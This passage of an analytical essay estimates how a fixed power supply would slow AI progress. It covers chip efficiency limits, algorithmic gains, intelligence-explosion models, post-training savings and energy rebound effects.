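Capability scores lead to a similar conclusion. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 points a year, and that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 points a year if training computation stayed fixed. Chips that improve by a factor of 1.34 a year would add another 0.05. At fixed power, a gain of 0.56 points, the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, would therefore take about 19 months instead of 12. The contribution from algorithms is uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year. At 0.1, the same gain would take almost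 four years, and at 0.5 it would take about 12 months, as it does now.

A company whose site had a fixed power supply could also make some one-time gains. The largest training runs probably draw about 200 MW, so giving one run the site's whole gigawatt would multiply its computation by five. GPUs use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI, and raising this to 60% would give another factor of 1.5. Doubling the length of the run would bring the combined increase to a factor of 15, or one year of normal growth. But the site would have no power left for experiments or customers during the run.

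### How long chips could keep improving

The central estimate of the limit for ordinary chips is 207 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.34 a year, chips would reach that limit about 18 years after the H100 (ln 207 / ln 1.34), or around 2040.

If chips improve by a factor of 1.2 a year, the rate for 16-bit arithmetic since 2022, they would take 29 years to reach the limit. If only a thirtyfold improvement is possible, as less favourable assumptions about voltage and wires suggest, chips that improve by a factor of 1.34 a year would reach the limit in under 12 years, around 2034. The estimate leaves out memory, which could stop the gains sooner.

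Chip improvements during a five-year freeze would use up only a factor of 4.3 of this room. Progress at the frozen site would depend much more on algorithms than on chips. If chips stopped improving immediately but algorithms still got 3 times better every year, the site would progress at 41% of the normal pace, compared with 51% if chips kept improving.

### Does algorithmic progress need more computation?

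The example assumes that algorithms would improve as fast at a site with fixed power as at one with growing power. This is its weakest assumption, because some algorithms save more compute on larger runs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better level. Extending this trend to the typical large training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. Most other improvements they tested saved less than half the computation, and the fraction saved didn't grow on larger runs.

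Researchers attribute 88% of the algorithmic gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to Transformers and a better division of computation between model size and the amount of training text. They conclude that energy constraints on computation could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

A freeze wouldn't remove all of this 88%. A laboratory that had 2023's computation all along would still have gained the full 352-fold advantage when it adopted the Transformer. But its progress would have come in one jump followed by much smaller improvements, while a growing laboratory's advantage widened every year. Progress under a freeze would therefore depend on how often researchers discover something as good as the Transformer.

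An obvious weakness of this evidence is that the models had at most 29 million weights, while the estimate for 2023 concerns runs more than 10,000 times larger than any in the experiment. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for the same effect in data on existing models and found it negligible. Epoch AI adds that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training computation, which better data seems to explain more easily. It also compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same amount of computation to train but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That implies an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year with no growth in computation.

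Patel and Han's experiment is also relevant here because it compared the methods at the same amount of computation. At 1e19 FLOP, six years of better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation, while six years of better model designs helped only as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant, because much of it made larger runs possible, for example by preventing training from breaking down. That work would be less useful to a company whose runs had stopped growing.

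The rate of 1.57 times a year probably doesn't apply to leading models, which use about 100 million times as much computation. Some design improvements help only at large scale. Better data might help large models less, because they can also learn from text that a small model should skip.

Researchers also need computation to discover improvements. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Small experiments aren't always enough, because many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past algorithmic improvements would never have happened if computation hadn't become cheaper, because researchers couldn't have afforded the trial and error.

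*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) provides a model for roughly estimating this. In this model, when progress is steady, the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to that of research effort. Research effort grows at the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by what companies spend on each input.

Suppose a third of the spending goes to researchers, whose number grows 2.5 times a year, and the rest to computation, which grows 3.3 times. These are close to the figures that the paper cites, and they make research effort grow by

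2.5^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3) ≈ 3 times a year

At fixed power, computation for research would grow by a factor of only 1.34 a year, and research effort by 1.65. Algorithmic improvement would slow from a factor of 3 a year to about 1.65. The site's effective compute would then grow 2.2-fold a year, or about 50-fold in five years, and the pace of that growth would fall to 29% of normal.

The slowdown would come gradually, so the real five-year total would be between 50 and the original 1,000. The result also assumes that more researchers can partly make up for missing computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure whether they can, but it was inconclusive.

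### AI doing AI research on fixed hardware

If AI systems take over the research, the number of researchers may no longer limit progress. Better AI could find better algorithms, which would make the AI better still, and progress could accelerate without new chips. Advocates call this a software intelligence explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Those are years of progress at recent rates, which include the growth of computation, so they expect software alone to more than make up for the lack of growth in power.

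*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, also describes one feedback loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which it builds more of them. Of the paper's three loops, only building more chips would necessarily take more power, but any of them could stop at a physical limit.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson counts a shortage of computation for experiments among the strongest objections to such an explosion. A thousand times as many researchers can't run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. The objection is strongest if laboratories already have plenty of researchers but too little computation. But a laboratory with a million chips and one researcher would gain a great deal from hiring more, and computation has grown somewhat faster than staff, so real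 laboratories may still be short of good researchers. Better researchers could also choose more informative experiments, or learn more from small ones.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the feedback has to be for progress to be self-sustaining, which they define as speeding up with no growth in human labour or training computation. The product of three quantities has to exceed one: how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency.

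Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on Epoch AI's index, where multiplying effective compute by e adds about 6.5 points. If a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 1%, the loop can sustain itself only if each point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive, which matches the paper's threshold. They estimate from the speed-ups AI engineers report that each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents arrived. The loop is not yet self-sustaining by their estimate, but they think it is getting stronger.

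Even a loop that passed the threshold might soon run out of easy improvements. AI is most useful for work that it can test quickly, such as speeding up the small programs that run on a chip. If those programs already use half of the chip's capability, research can make them at most twice as fast. Progress would accelerate for a while and then depend on the things AI was worse at improving.

Epoch AI thinks earlier studies underestimated the rate of algorithmic progress, which would make an intelligence explosion more likely. But it also thinks they ignored how much of that progress needed larger training runs, and on balance it considers an explosion less likely than before. It still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in software in one year. Shortages of training data could also slow an explosion, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent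 an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that they wouldn't stop it.

AI systems that do research also use power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, was recently doubling about every month. Another year at that rate would multiply it about 4,000-fold. If a company's power supply were fixed, running more AI researchers would leave less power for their experiments.

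### A better model from less training

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training. Until 2024, most developers spent about a hundred times as much computation on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training.

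In Epoch's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, OpenAI could have achieved the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, about a ninth as much in total. It could therefore train a smaller model and still beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including programming.

GPT-5 was typical in this respect. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the computation used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, but some of those runs didn't produce the best models. Most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training computation.

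These comparisons count only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 as a whole probably took more computation than developing GPT-4.5. GPT-5 shows that a better model doesn't need a larger final run, but not that OpenAI could have found the new methods on a fixed power supply.

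The saving was also partly temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training computation and grows at that rate, it equals pre-training in eight months, and further growth adds substantially to the total. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training computation than GPT-4.5.

### Cheaper tasks and more of them

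The energy needed to do a task at a given quality has also fallen quickly, as Google's 33-fold reduction per prompt suggests. The price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI. Prices are weaker evidence because competition can lower them even if energy use stays the same.

Users and developers have used much of this saving to run harder tasks. Reasoning multiplied the energy per answer by 150 in DeepSeek's version of Llama. Even if the energy per token fell tenfold, each answer would still use 15 times as much energy as before, and agents use even more.

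Economists call it a rebound when greater efficiency leads people to use more of something. If the additional use exceeds the saving, total consumption rises, as William Stanley Jevons observed of coal and steam engines in 1865. This may be happening with AI, since electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025 while the energy per prompt fell. But the models also became more useful, so some of the growth would have happened without any efficiency gains.

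If power were fixed, the rebound couldn't raise total electricity use. Companies could turn each efficiency gain into more tokens, but if demand grew faster than efficiency, they would have to raise prices or limit how much each customer could use. Training would also take power away from serving customers. A 200 MW run lasting 100 days uses 480 GWh, enough for about 1.7 billion agent tasks of a million tokens each at one joule per token. A company whose power had stopped growing would have to give up those tasks, and the revenue from them, for each run of that size.
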